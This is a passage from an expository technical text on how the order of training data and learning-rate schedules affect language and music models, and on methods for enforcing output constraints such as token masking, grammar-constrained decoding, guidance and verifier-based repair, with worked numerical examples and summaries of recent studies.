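A training re-evaluation curve plots the finished model's loss on each training batch against the step at which the model was trained on that batch. All the batches come from the same mixture of text, so differences in loss mainly reflect when the model learned from them. The curve would be flat if the model retained all its data equally well. In practice it has a low point, often late in training, and the loss on early batches is close to the loss on text the model was never trained on.

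The researchers expected good data to help most at this low point. They tested this on language models with 610 million parameters, each trained on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a blend rich in code. They divided training into ten equal parts and trained ten models, placing the code blend in a different part each time. They then measured the loss on new text from the code blend, and repeated the test with three learning rate schedules.

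With every schedule, the best position for the code was where the curve was lowest, and placing it there also gave better results than spreading it evenly through training. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best position was before this drop, even though the usual training loss, measured on new batches, fell quickly after it, which could suggest that good data belonged there. The formula for cᵢ makes the earlier position plausible, because the last update before such a drop has about 100 times the weight of the first one after it.

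When the learning rate fell in a straight line to zero, the curve turned upwards just before the end. The ten parts were too large to test different positions within the last tenth, so this experiment alone does not show that good data should come slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper by Bergsma and others, reports the same shape, and also that models fitted the end of their training data much more closely when the rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak.

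### Why the largest weight is not the best position

In the 3,000-step example with a straight line to zero, the largest weight is at 42% of training, but the low point of a measured curve usually comes much later. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the difference to drift. An early update moves the parameters in a direction that suits its batch at that time. As the parameters change, a different direction would suit the same batch, so the old update helps less, even if its weight is large. They therefore add a correction for the time at which the model received the batch:

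L̂_re(t̂) = 1 − c(t̂)^p · t̂^m

Here t̂ is the fraction of training completed, c(t̂) is the normalised weight of the update, and p and m are exponents. The researchers fix p at 0.5 and estimate m from smaller models. A larger m means more drift and less credit for early data. In the 3,000-step example, m = 1 would move the predicted low point from step 1,270 to about step 2,170, and m = 5 to about step 2,730.

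The estimate of m depends on the number of training tokens per parameter and on how quickly weight decay shrinks old updates. This speed is measured by the timescale τ = 1/(ηλT), the fraction of training over which the parameters average their updates. In the example with a constant rate, τ is 1/(0.001 × 3,000), or about 0.33. A longer timescale moves the low point earlier. When the timescale and tokens per parameter were the same, the curves had almost the same shape in models whose training computation differed by a factor of 1,000.

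After fitting m on models with 111 million parameters, the researchers predicted the curves of models with up to 3.3 billion. The correlation between predicted and measured curves was about 0.98. Developers can therefore estimate the best position before they start an expensive training run. However, the formula predicts only the shape of the curve, not how far the loss will fall at the low point, and a lower curve under another schedule does not reliably mean a better model.

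Bergsma and colleagues also use the formula to explain a result from Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta. Meta's researchers added school mathematics problems at the end of training, which helped the model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. The larger model received the problems in its last 40 million tokens, or about three updates, while its learning rate was falling to zero, so those updates had almost no weight. This explanation is plausible, but the larger model may also have had less to gain, and nobody retrained it with the problems placed earlier.

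The most direct test of placing data before the end used a 3.9-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The researchers trained it on another 18 billion tokens, of which 1.3 billion contained extra mathematics. At all three learning rates they tried, putting the mathematics halfway through this second stage gave a lower loss on mathematical text than putting it at the end. The differences were small, as expected when the special data takes up only 0.14% of all the training steps. At the highest learning rate, even the better position left the model worse than it was before the second stage.

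### Good data late, learning rate low

Developers often save their best data for the end of training because the model has less time to forget it. But by then the learning rate is too low for the model to make much use of that data. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Kairong Luo and others with identifying this problem.

Zhu and colleagues analysed the trade-off in a simple mathematical model, where good data differs from poor data only in having less random error in its labels. Up to constant factors, the expected error after training for a time T is

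E ≈ T^(−s) + η ∫₀ᵀ K(T − t) · σ²(t)/b(t) dt

The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and s sets how fast this shrinks. The second is the accumulated effect of random errors. Here σ²(t) is the amount of error in the data at time t, b(t) is the number of examples in a batch, and K shrinks with the time since the update. In one tested case, K is (T − t + 1)^(−1.5), so an error 99 units of time before the end has a thousandth of the effect of one at the end.

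If the batch size is constant, the best plan is to keep the good data for the end, where errors do the most damage. Larger batches average out more of the error, much as a lower learning rate does. When the batch size follows the growth schedule that would be best for data of constant quality, the position of the good data makes no difference. The mathematical model assumes a linear function and includes no forgetting except of random error, so it explains the conflict better than it predicts the behaviour of a particular network.

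In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the video company Bilibili tested how the order of training data interacts with the learning-rate schedule. They used a cosine schedule and a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, each with and without a higher proportion of curated text, such as books and academic papers, in the last 10% of training. WSD with the extra curated text had the highest average score on six benchmarks, at 38.10. With the cosine schedule, the extra curated text slightly lowered the score.

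In the calculation for 3,000 steps, the last tenth of the updates has about four times as much weight with WSD as with the cosine schedule. This fits the first result but does not explain why good data would do harm. Li and colleagues suspect that a model needs time to adjust to a new mixture and that the cosine schedule's learning rate is too low for this, but they have not tested it. They report one run for each combination, so the small loss could also be due to chance.

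Another of their experiments shows how much a small amount of late data can change a model. Starting from the same partly trained model, they ran two final phases of 50,000 steps, which differed only in whether instructions and answers made up 7% of the data. The model trained with instructions scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test (51.21 versus 43.75), and on school mathematics (28.89 versus 12.81). It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (57.80 versus 63.21). They did not try the same instructions earlier in training, so placing them late may have contributed little to these differences.

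### Sorting the data from worst to best

The experiments at Bilibili changed the mixture of data as well as its timing, but Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of order in *Puro-2B*. They trained a language model with about 2 billion parameters on 439 billion tokens, then continued from that point with a pool of 960 billion more. In one version, they shuffled the pool. In two others, they sorted the texts from each source by quality score, where one was available, and presented the best last. They sorted each source separately to keep the mixture of sources roughly constant.

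| Order of the second pool | Learning rate near the end | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Falling | 1 |
| Worst to best | Falling | 1.65 |
| Worst to best | Constant, with six saved versions averaged | 2.40 |

A cost efficiency of 1.65 means that shuffled data would need 1.65 times the training budget to reach the same average score on 15 benchmarks. The researchers estimated this figure from a curve fitted to runs with shuffled data. Sorting helped even while the learning rate was falling, so the decay did not waste all of the late data.

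In the third version, the constant rate gives the last texts more weight but also leaves more random variation in the parameters. Averaging several saved versions of the model removes some of that variation. None of the three versions combines averaging with shuffled data, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase from 1.65 to 2.40 is due to the order. The third version kept its advantage over the first after the researchers fine-tuned both on the same mathematics problems.

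Good data can also help at the start of training. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, looked for texts that would help a network learn to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. If a text states that "dax" goes with 7, for example, the network should predict 7 when "dax" occurs again. They moved 1.2 billion tokens of such text to the start of training without changing the total set of 100 billion tokens. Trained in this order, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters took 82 billion tokens to reach the final validation result of normal training, and it was still ahead at 100 billion.

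One experiment compared three orders of the same data in a model with 160 million parameters. Training first on texts that exercised the whole process, then on texts that concentrated on the matching step, worked better than mixing the two kinds or reversing their order. It lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, overall and on mathematics and code, but not on web text. An order that helps with one kind of data may therefore not help with another.

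### Does a curriculum still help larger models?

A curriculum traditionally orders training data from easy to hard. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested three such curricula on Pythia language models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. They cut the training text into pieces of 2,048 tokens and sorted these by the age at which people usually learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs, then compared each order with a random shuffle of the same pieces. They tested all four orders on models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, but only shuffling and verb variety on a model with 1 billion.

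Sorting the data made training steadier for small models. In models with up to 70 million parameters, shuffled data gave noisier gradients, meaning updates from single batches differed more from the average direction. In models with up to 160 million, shuffling also led to signs late in training that the layer producing the logits had reached the limit of its capacity. These differences were much smaller at 410 million parameters. Models went through the same sequence of learning phases under every order, which suggests that the order changed how long each phase lasted without creating new ones.

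The direction of the order also mattered, since a small model lost much of its gain in accuracy when Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order. But they could not attribute the gain to easy texts coming first, because sorting also changed which sources the model learned from at each stage. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put much of the program code early and much of the general web text late. The highest-scoring texts, which came last, also included keyword lists and other poor material, so "hard" describes them only loosely.

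This result doesn't contradict the gains in Puro-2B, although that model is larger than any in the Pythia study. Luo and colleagues sorted by quality, kept the mixture of sources roughly constant and adjusted the learning rate to the order. Elgaar and Amiri sorted by features of the vocabulary and used the original Pythia settings throughout.

### Forgetting and replay

Fine-tuning is an extreme case of ordering, because all the specialised data comes after all the general data. Developers often mix some general data into fine-tuning, a method known as replay, to prevent the model from forgetting its general abilities. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replay can also improve performance on the specialised data.

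The researchers trained language models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, using only 4 million tokens of specialised data, which they could repeat several times. They then estimated how many specialised tokens the standard method would need to match the loss of each replay method. A value of 1.5 in the table means it would need 1.5 times as many.

| Specialised data | Replay in separate fine-tuning | Replay in one continuous run | Continuous run, with some specialised data moved earlier if that helps |
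|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

The first column uses a different standard method from the other two. In separate fine-tuning, the learning rate starts a new cycle with the specialised data. A continuous run has a single cycle, and in these experiments the learning rate fell only in the last 10% of it. Kotha and Liang report that this late fall made the mathematics data worth about 28 times as much as a gradual fall over the whole run did. The specialised data came last in both cases, so the result strongly supports the argument that lowering the learning rate early wastes late data.

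Replay was most useful when the specialised data was new to the model. When 75% of the code examples had already appeared in the earlier stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm. This suggests that an abrupt change of data is part of the problem, which fits with what Li and colleagues suspect, that a model needs time to adjust.

The method also worked on a larger scale. Kotha and Liang trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of Basque, and mixing in general text improved its answers to Basque questions by 2%. They didn't have Meta's original training data, so they used a public collection instead.

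The designers of a guitar model could use replay in the same way. If they train the model on a broad collection of folk tunes and then fine-tune it on flamenco, mixing some of the folk tunes into the flamenco data should reduce forgetting. Replay might also improve the model's flamenco, although Kotha and Liang tested only text.

### Traces of when a model learned something

Training order can leave a trace in a model that loss and accuracy do not reveal. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) describes fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter language model in six stages. Each stage contained questions and answers about a different group of famous people, with random strings in place of their names. The kinds of facts were the same in every stage, so only the timing differed systematically.

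They then asked the model about the people and recorded the values inside the network. A simple classifier, called a probe, used these values to tell whether a person came from the first or last stage, with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers tested the probe on people it had not been trained on, so it had learned a general sign of when a person appeared in training. Neighbouring stages were harder to distinguish, especially the early ones.

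The sign seems to reflect the most recent training more than the first. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group's average values moved toward the "most recent" end of the scale. Training longer on a group also moved its values in that direction. But recency cannot be the whole explanation. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, the model had been trained on every group equally recently, yet the probe still reached about 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

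Weight decay can't be the cause either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had switched it off, so later training steps did not shrink earlier updates, and they kept the learning rate constant. They also checked whether the probe relied on simple differences, such as the overall size of the internal values or the model's confidence in its answers, but neither explained most of the probe's success.

After additional training, the model could name the training stage in which a random string had appeared, choosing correctly between two stages 79.8% of the time. It is unclear whether language models use this information without such training. If they do, the order of training data could affect which of two contradictory claims a model repeats. The experiments used fairly small models and artificial data, and the researchers do not know whether the same trace of training order appears in models trained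 from scratch or in image generators.

### Order and outputs beyond the training range

These experiments measured loss, benchmark scores and internal values, which are poor measures of the range of a model's outputs. For example, a music model's loss hardly changes when the model assigns slightly more probability to pitches outside its training data. Two training orders could therefore produce models that have almost the same loss but generate different numbers of unplayable notes.

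El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, provide closer evidence because they tested models on sentences longer than any in training. The training sentences had three to eight words and came from 96 artificial languages with different word orders. In the curriculum, the models started with three-word sentences and moved up one word at a time, and each later stage took 5% of its material from each earlier length. The table gives perplexity for languages with the basic word order of English. Lower values mean that the model gave the test sentences a higher probability.

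| Model | Length of test sentences | Shuffled | Shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3–8 words | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Transformer | 9–10 words | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| Transformer | 11–20 words | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| LSTM (an older type of network) | 3–8 words | 38.7 | 44.5 |
| LSTM | 9–10 words | 88.0 | 101.9 |
| LSTM | 11–20 words | 160.7 | 119.3 |

The curriculum made both models worse at sentences of familiar length and better at the longest ones. Recency may explain part of this, since eight-word sentences made up 75% of the last stage. However, the transformer got worse on long sentences in languages where the object comes first and the verb last.

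The order also changed which languages were easy to learn. Across the 96 languages, the LSTM's perplexities with and without the curriculum had a correlation of only 0.036 on short sentences. The curriculum made the models worse at recognising grammatical errors. When the researchers put the wrong type of verb in a sentence, the transformer gave the correct version a higher probability 81.0% of the time after shuffled training and 74.4% after the curriculum. A model can therefore give more probability to long sentences and still be less reliable at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

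El-Naggar and colleagues did not generate sentences and count the errors. For a direct test in music, researchers could train several models on the same guitar tunes in each of three orders: low tunes first, high tunes first, and shuffled. They could then generate 10,000 notes from each model and count how many fall outside pitches 40 to 88. If the true rate were 1% and the notes were independent, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so a rise to 1.5% would be easy to detect. Training several models per order would show whether differences between orders exceed those between models trained in the same order. Repeating the test with constant and falling learning rates would show how much of the effect depends on the schedule.

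## How designers set limits, and what the limits cost

Designers who need a token model to have a firm lower limit at pitch 40 have to add it themselves, because neither the content nor the order of the training data provides one. They can add it in the output format, during sampling or in a check on the finished piece. A limit in the format can't be broken, but it can express only simple rules. A final check can test almost anything, but only after the program has used the computation needed to generate the piece.

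### Leaving outputs out of the format

A guitar model whose vocabulary contains only pitches 40 to 88 cannot output pitch 30, even when its predictions are uncertain. The format can also exclude combinations. If every chord has six slots, one for each string, and each slot holds a fret number or a rest, no chord can have seven notes. Pitches 41 and 42 also cannot sound together, because both need the lowest string. The format still allows fret 1 on one string with fret 20 on another, which no hand can reach.

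A vocabulary applies the same limit everywhere. Some guitarists tune the lowest string down two semitones, to pitch 38, and this model could never write that note for them. An orchestral model's vocabulary has to include every note that any of the instruments can play, so stopping the flute part from going below the flute's lowest note requires a limit that depends on the context.

### Masking forbidden tokens

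A mask changes the logits just before softmax. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write it as

q = softmax(ℓ + m), where mᵢ = 0 if token i is allowed and −∞ if it is not

Here ℓ is the list of logits. Because exp(−∞) is 0, a forbidden token gets a probability of exactly zero. The table shows a model with four pitch tokens and a mask that forbids pitch 30.

| Pitch | Logit | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
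|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 53.4% | 66.5% |
| 67 | 1 | 19.7% | 24.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 19.7% | 0% |
| 76 | 0 | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Softmax redistributes the forbidden tokens' 19.7% probability among the allowed tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so pitch 64 remains 2.7 times as likely as pitch 67. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts forbidding tokens this way with prompts and fine-tuning, which change a token's probability but still allow the model to generate it.

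The list of forbidden tokens can change from step to step. In SymPAC, the music model trained on a million transcribed songs, Chen and colleagues use a finite-state machine, a small program that tracks the current place in the format and lists the tokens that may come next. A token that starts a bar must be followed by a genre token, and if the user has asked for rock, only the rock token is available. The machine can also force the chord labels that a user requests, but it leaves the notes to the model, which may be why the notes matched the requested chords only about 87% of the time.

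Program code and database queries have nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, that require a full grammar. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser determines at each step which tokens can still lead to a complete valid output, and the decoder masks the rest. Alpay and Senturk prove that every output completed this way is valid. *Decode-Time Grammars* points out that this does not guarantee that the model will finish or that the program it writes will do the right thing.

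The way designers write a grammar also affects how much computation parsing takes. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that allow exactly the same strings and therefore give the same masks. The parser's work per token stays constant with one grammar, but with the other, a parser that tracks every possible analysis does work that grows with the square of the length.

### How masking distorts whole sequences

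A mask tests whether a valid continuation exists, not how likely the model is to write one. For example, when the model with four pitches writes tunes of two notes, it gives the unplayable pitch 30 a probability of 80% after pitch 64, but only 10% after 67 or 76. The table compares masking at each note with rejection, in which the model writes without a mask and the program discards every tune that contains pitch 30.

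| First note | Chance that the second note is playable | Share of tunes with masking | Share of tunes with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20% | 66.5% | 30.6% |
| 67 | 90% | 24.5% | 50.7% |
| 76 | 90% | 9.0% | 18.7% |

With masking, two thirds of the tunes start on 64, although the model seldom continues from there with a playable note. Rejection keeps the model's own preferences among the valid tunes. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this goal as a formula:

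P(s | valid) / P(s′ | valid) = P(s) / P(s′)

If the model assigns one valid sequence, s, three times the probability of another, s′, then s should still be three times as likely as s′ under the constraint.

The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example in which the valid outputs are 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that begins with 1. The model assigns the same probability to each of these 17 strings. With masking, the program picks 0 as the first digit half the time and must then continue with zeros, so it writes 00000 in half of its outputs instead of one in 17.

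Rejection has no such bias, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no limit on how many outputs a program might discard before it finds a valid one. About 35% of the two-note tunes pass, but in the earlier example of a 2,000-note guitar piece, where each note had a 0.36% chance of being unplayable, only about one piece in 1,300 would. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes compromises that differ in how far the program goes back after an error. Masking goes back one token, a method called ASAp goes back to the beginning, and the paper's own method usually goes back to a recent point where the model was uncertain.

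### Correcting the distortion

Masking would match rejection exactly if the program also multiplied each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued freely from that token. In the two-note example, the weights for the first note would be 53.4 × 0.2, 19.7 × 0.9 and 7.2 × 0.9, which give the shares in the last column. For long outputs, nobody can calculate this chance exactly, because it depends on every possible continuation.

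Özgü and colleagues estimate it with a small model called SHIM. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs with a language model and record which are valid. SHIM then learns to predict validity from the parser's current state, the unfinished word and the next token. They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 14 grammars for short formulas on binary numbers. The table gives averages over the 14 grammars, where a divergence of 0 means that the method exactly preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs.

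| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, which learns from repeated sampling | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

ASAp should approach the correct distribution if it runs for long enough, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because it needed so much computation. Its poor score reflects that limit. On four database queries, SHIM was less consistent, and masking alone was still best on one of them. On the full grammar for one query, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output.

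Divergence only measures how closely the outputs match the model's own probabilities, so a low value does not mean that the outputs are good. If the model writes pitch 30 after 64 because of an isolated fault, masking repairs the tune, while an exact correction makes tunes that start on 64 rarer for no musical reason.

*GrammarRL* (2026) retrains the model with reinforcement learning. It generates outputs with the mask on and favours those that score well as a whole, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Masked diffusion has a related problem, because separately predicted tokens may form an invalid sequence. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) describes an existing decoder that considers only valid complete sequences at every denoising step. Applying the constraint at every step is still different from requiring only that the final result be valid.

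### When a limit forbids something valid

These corrections depend on the rule being right. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a mask that checked the syntax and data types of TypeScript programs but was stricter than TypeScript itself. It did not support imports, user-defined types or references to functions defined later.

Biagiola and colleagues gave six language models 159 programming problems, with and without the mask, and ran the resulting programs against tests. Without the mask, all six models solved more problems on average at almost every temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, solved 82.3% without the mask and 72.3% with it. They explain that when the mask blocks the most likely continuation, the model has to use a less likely one, and may then produce aimless text until it reaches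 the time or token limit. Qwen reached one of these limits in about 3.5% of runs, which can explain only part of the ten-point gap.

Researchers tested syntax masks that varied in how much valid code they wrongly blocked. A mask that allowed all valid code improved results by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Masks that blocked some valid code lowered results by up to 97%. Fine-tuning a model on code that the stricter type mask accepts reduced timeouts by 53% to 73%, because the model then tried forbidden continuations less often.

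A mask for guitar pitches could do similar damage. If the training data include tunes for a guitar with a lowered bottom string, a mask that blocks pitches below 40 removes the note 38 that those tunes lead to. The program then picks another note, and the model continues from it.

### Steering diffusion towards a rule

A continuous diffusion model has no list of tokens to mask. Designers can clip its values, as with the thresholding of pixels, or add a term to the score:

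ŝ(x) = s(x) − λ∇R(x)

R(x) measures how far the estimated finished item is from satisfying the rule, and λ sets the strength of the correction. This has the same form as classifier guidance, with a written rule in place of the classifier.

Many musical rules have no useful gradient. The number of notes in a bar, for example, jumps from 8 to 9 with nothing in between. The program can instead try several next steps and keep the best. If a bar should have 8 notes, and four candidate steps lead to estimates of 11, 9, 6 and 12, the program continues from the one with 9. Yujia Huang and colleagues used this kind of search on written music in 2024, with rules for features such as note density and chords. With four candidates, each step needs about four times as many estimates from the network.

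Guidance makes a violation less likely but does not rule it out, so the bar in this example may still have 9 notes. If λ is very large, the correction can push the sample into regions where the network's estimates are unreliable, as happens when strong text guidance oversaturates an image.

### Checking and repairing a finished piece

Some rules concern whole passages and several instruments at once. Twelve-tone composition, a method developed by Arnold Schoenberg, has many such rules. The composer puts the twelve notes of the octave in a fixed order, called a row, in which each note occurs once. The composer can then start the row on any of the twelve notes, run it forwards or backwards, and keep its intervals or turn them upside down, which gives up to 48 forms.

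Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition*, built a system in which a language model plans the piece and proposes notes, and an ordinary program checks them. One of its rules is that two voices may not sound the same note at the same time, in any octave. When a proposed note breaks this rule, the program tries the following repairs in order:

1. Shorten the note.
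2. Shorten the long note in the other voice that it clashes with.
3. Move the note to a free moment nearby.
4. Ask the language model to change the note.
5. Ask the language model to rewrite that segment of the row.

If nothing works, the program leaves a rest. It tries each section up to three times and keeps the version with the fewest recorded violations. The finished piece must then pass a separate check before release.

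Dai and colleagues argue that masking cannot enforce such rules, because a token and those before it do not contain enough information. This depends on the format. If a model writes all the voices in order of time, a mask could compare each new note with those still sounding. But their system proposes notes for all the voices in parallel, so the clashes appear only when the program combines them.

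In the test, four language models each did 40 tasks three times, producing 480 pieces. "Raw" in the table means the model wrote the piece in a single attempt.

| Check | Raw | With checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Output is readable as notes | 85.4% | 100% |
| Notes follow the row | 27.1% | 99.4% |
| Every voice completes all twelve notes at least once | 67.3% | 95.6% |
| No clashes between voices | 33.5% | 58.3% |
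| No moment when all voices are silent | 74.4% | 77.7% |
| Piece passes the whole release check | 13.3% | 48.1% |

The system withheld the other 51.9% of the pieces. It did best on note order, because the program can assign each pitch directly from the row. Clashes were harder, because correcting one requires a change in timing that suits every voice. When Dai and colleagues also required each piece to match the stored plan of row forms, the pass rate fell to 35.4%, compared with 7.9% for raw outputs.

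Stating the rules in the prompt was a poor substitute for the full system. With one of the four models, the share of pieces that passed a narrower check, mainly for clashes, was 40 percentage points lower. When the model was asked to review and correct its own work, the share was 33 points lower than with the full system.

For this model, a run of the full system took 638 calls to the language model and 841 seconds, compared with one call and 77 seconds for a raw piece. Dai and colleagues did not test generating raw pieces until one passes, but a rough estimate is possible from their figures. If 13.3% of raw pieces pass, this method would take about 7.5 attempts, or roughly 10 minutes, per passing piece, compared with about 29 minutes for the full system. The estimate combines pass rates from four models with the running times of one, and some tasks may be so hard that raw attempts almost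 never pass. It also ignores musical quality. On a scale of flaws from 0 to 1, which rises when a piece is sparse, full of long chords or missing a voice, readable raw pieces averaged between 0.13 and 0.24 depending on the model, and readable pieces from the full system averaged about 0.05.

Dai and colleagues used this scale because a checker can give sparse music a high score. A few long chords break few rules, and a silent voice cannot clash with anything. In a version of the system without a language model, switching off the repairs raised the pass rate on the check for clashes by 5 points, but the pieces also had about 11 fewer notes on average, which left fewer chances for a clash.

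Five experts compared pieces in pairs without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the full system to raw generation in 82% to 90% of their choices on four measures, including coherence and overall quality. But the comparison covered only eight tasks, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

### Whether strict limits cost variety

One experiment suggested that a model cannot learn everything in its data without also learning things that do not belong there. In *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018) trained 187 autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits. They then tested the models on new digits and on 91,853 handwritten mathematical symbols, counting an image as within a model's range if the reconstruction was close enough to the original.

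| Model | Digits it could reconstruct | Symbols it could reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete coverage of digits | 99.5% | about 30% |
| Best compromise | 95% | about 10% |
| Few symbols | about 60% | 5% |

No model reconstructed every digit while rejecting every symbol. Digits and symbols consist of similar strokes, so a model that can represent an unusual 7 can often represent a symbol too. Kégl and colleagues limited their conclusion to this family of models. Their numbers also depend on how closely a reconstruction had to match the original to count, and a model that can reconstruct a symbol may rarely generate it.

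Their own experiment suggests a way around the trade-off. To check that the symbols did not look like digits, they trained a classifier on examples of both, and it made errors on only 0.2% of test images. It also classified most of the reconstructed symbols as symbols. A designer could therefore use a model with nearly complete coverage and filter its outputs with such a classifier. The classifier works because, unlike the autoencoders, it was trained on examples of what to reject. It might still miss kinds of symbol absent from its training data.

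The later theory of Kleinberg and Mullainathan supports part of the argument, since their method avoids errors by giving up breadth.

Research on chemistry models has compared a strict format with a filter. Chemists often write molecules as strings of characters in a format called SMILES, but a model can produce SMILES strings that do not describe any possible molecule. In another format, SELFIES, every string describes a valid molecule. In 2024, Michael Skinnider reported that models using SMILES matched the training molecules better than models using SELFIES, once a program had discarded the invalid strings. He found that the invalid strings tended to have low probability under the model, so the filter also removed many of the least reliable outputs.

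Suppose a model writes molecules as strings and is unsure about 10% of them. Of those, 40% are invalid, compared with 2% of the rest. After a filter removes the invalid strings, the uncertain ones make up 6.4% of what remains. If the format instead turns every string into a valid molecule, they still make up 10%, and the faults become odd but valid molecules that are much harder to find. Skinnider also found that enforcing validity introduced structural biases and made it harder for models to reach unfamiliar kinds of molecule. His results concern only two formats. A filter also works this well only when checking an output takes little effort and enough outputs pass.

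### An unusual protein that worked

A filter for validity can also let useful surprises through if it tests for what designers need rather than for similarity to the data. In 2025, Thomas Hayes and colleagues at EvolutionaryScale described such a case with ESM3, a model that generates proteins by filling in masked tokens. They gave the model a few features that a protein needs to glow green and let it fill in the rest.

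The researchers had bacteria produce a selection of the generated proteins and measured their light. One protein was very different from any known fluorescent protein and glowed about 50 times more weakly than natural ones. They started a second round from it and got a protein about as bright as natural ones. Only 58% of its sequence matched that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

A comparison with known proteins would have marked this sequence as an outlier, and a filter that accepts only familiar outputs might have rejected it. Measuring the protein's light could distinguish it from an error because this tested the intended function directly. The model's own probabilities could not show whether the protein would glow. The final protein shows that useful outputs exist far from the known examples, but because the researchers used the first measurement to choose where to search next,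 it does not show how often a model produces such outputs unaided.
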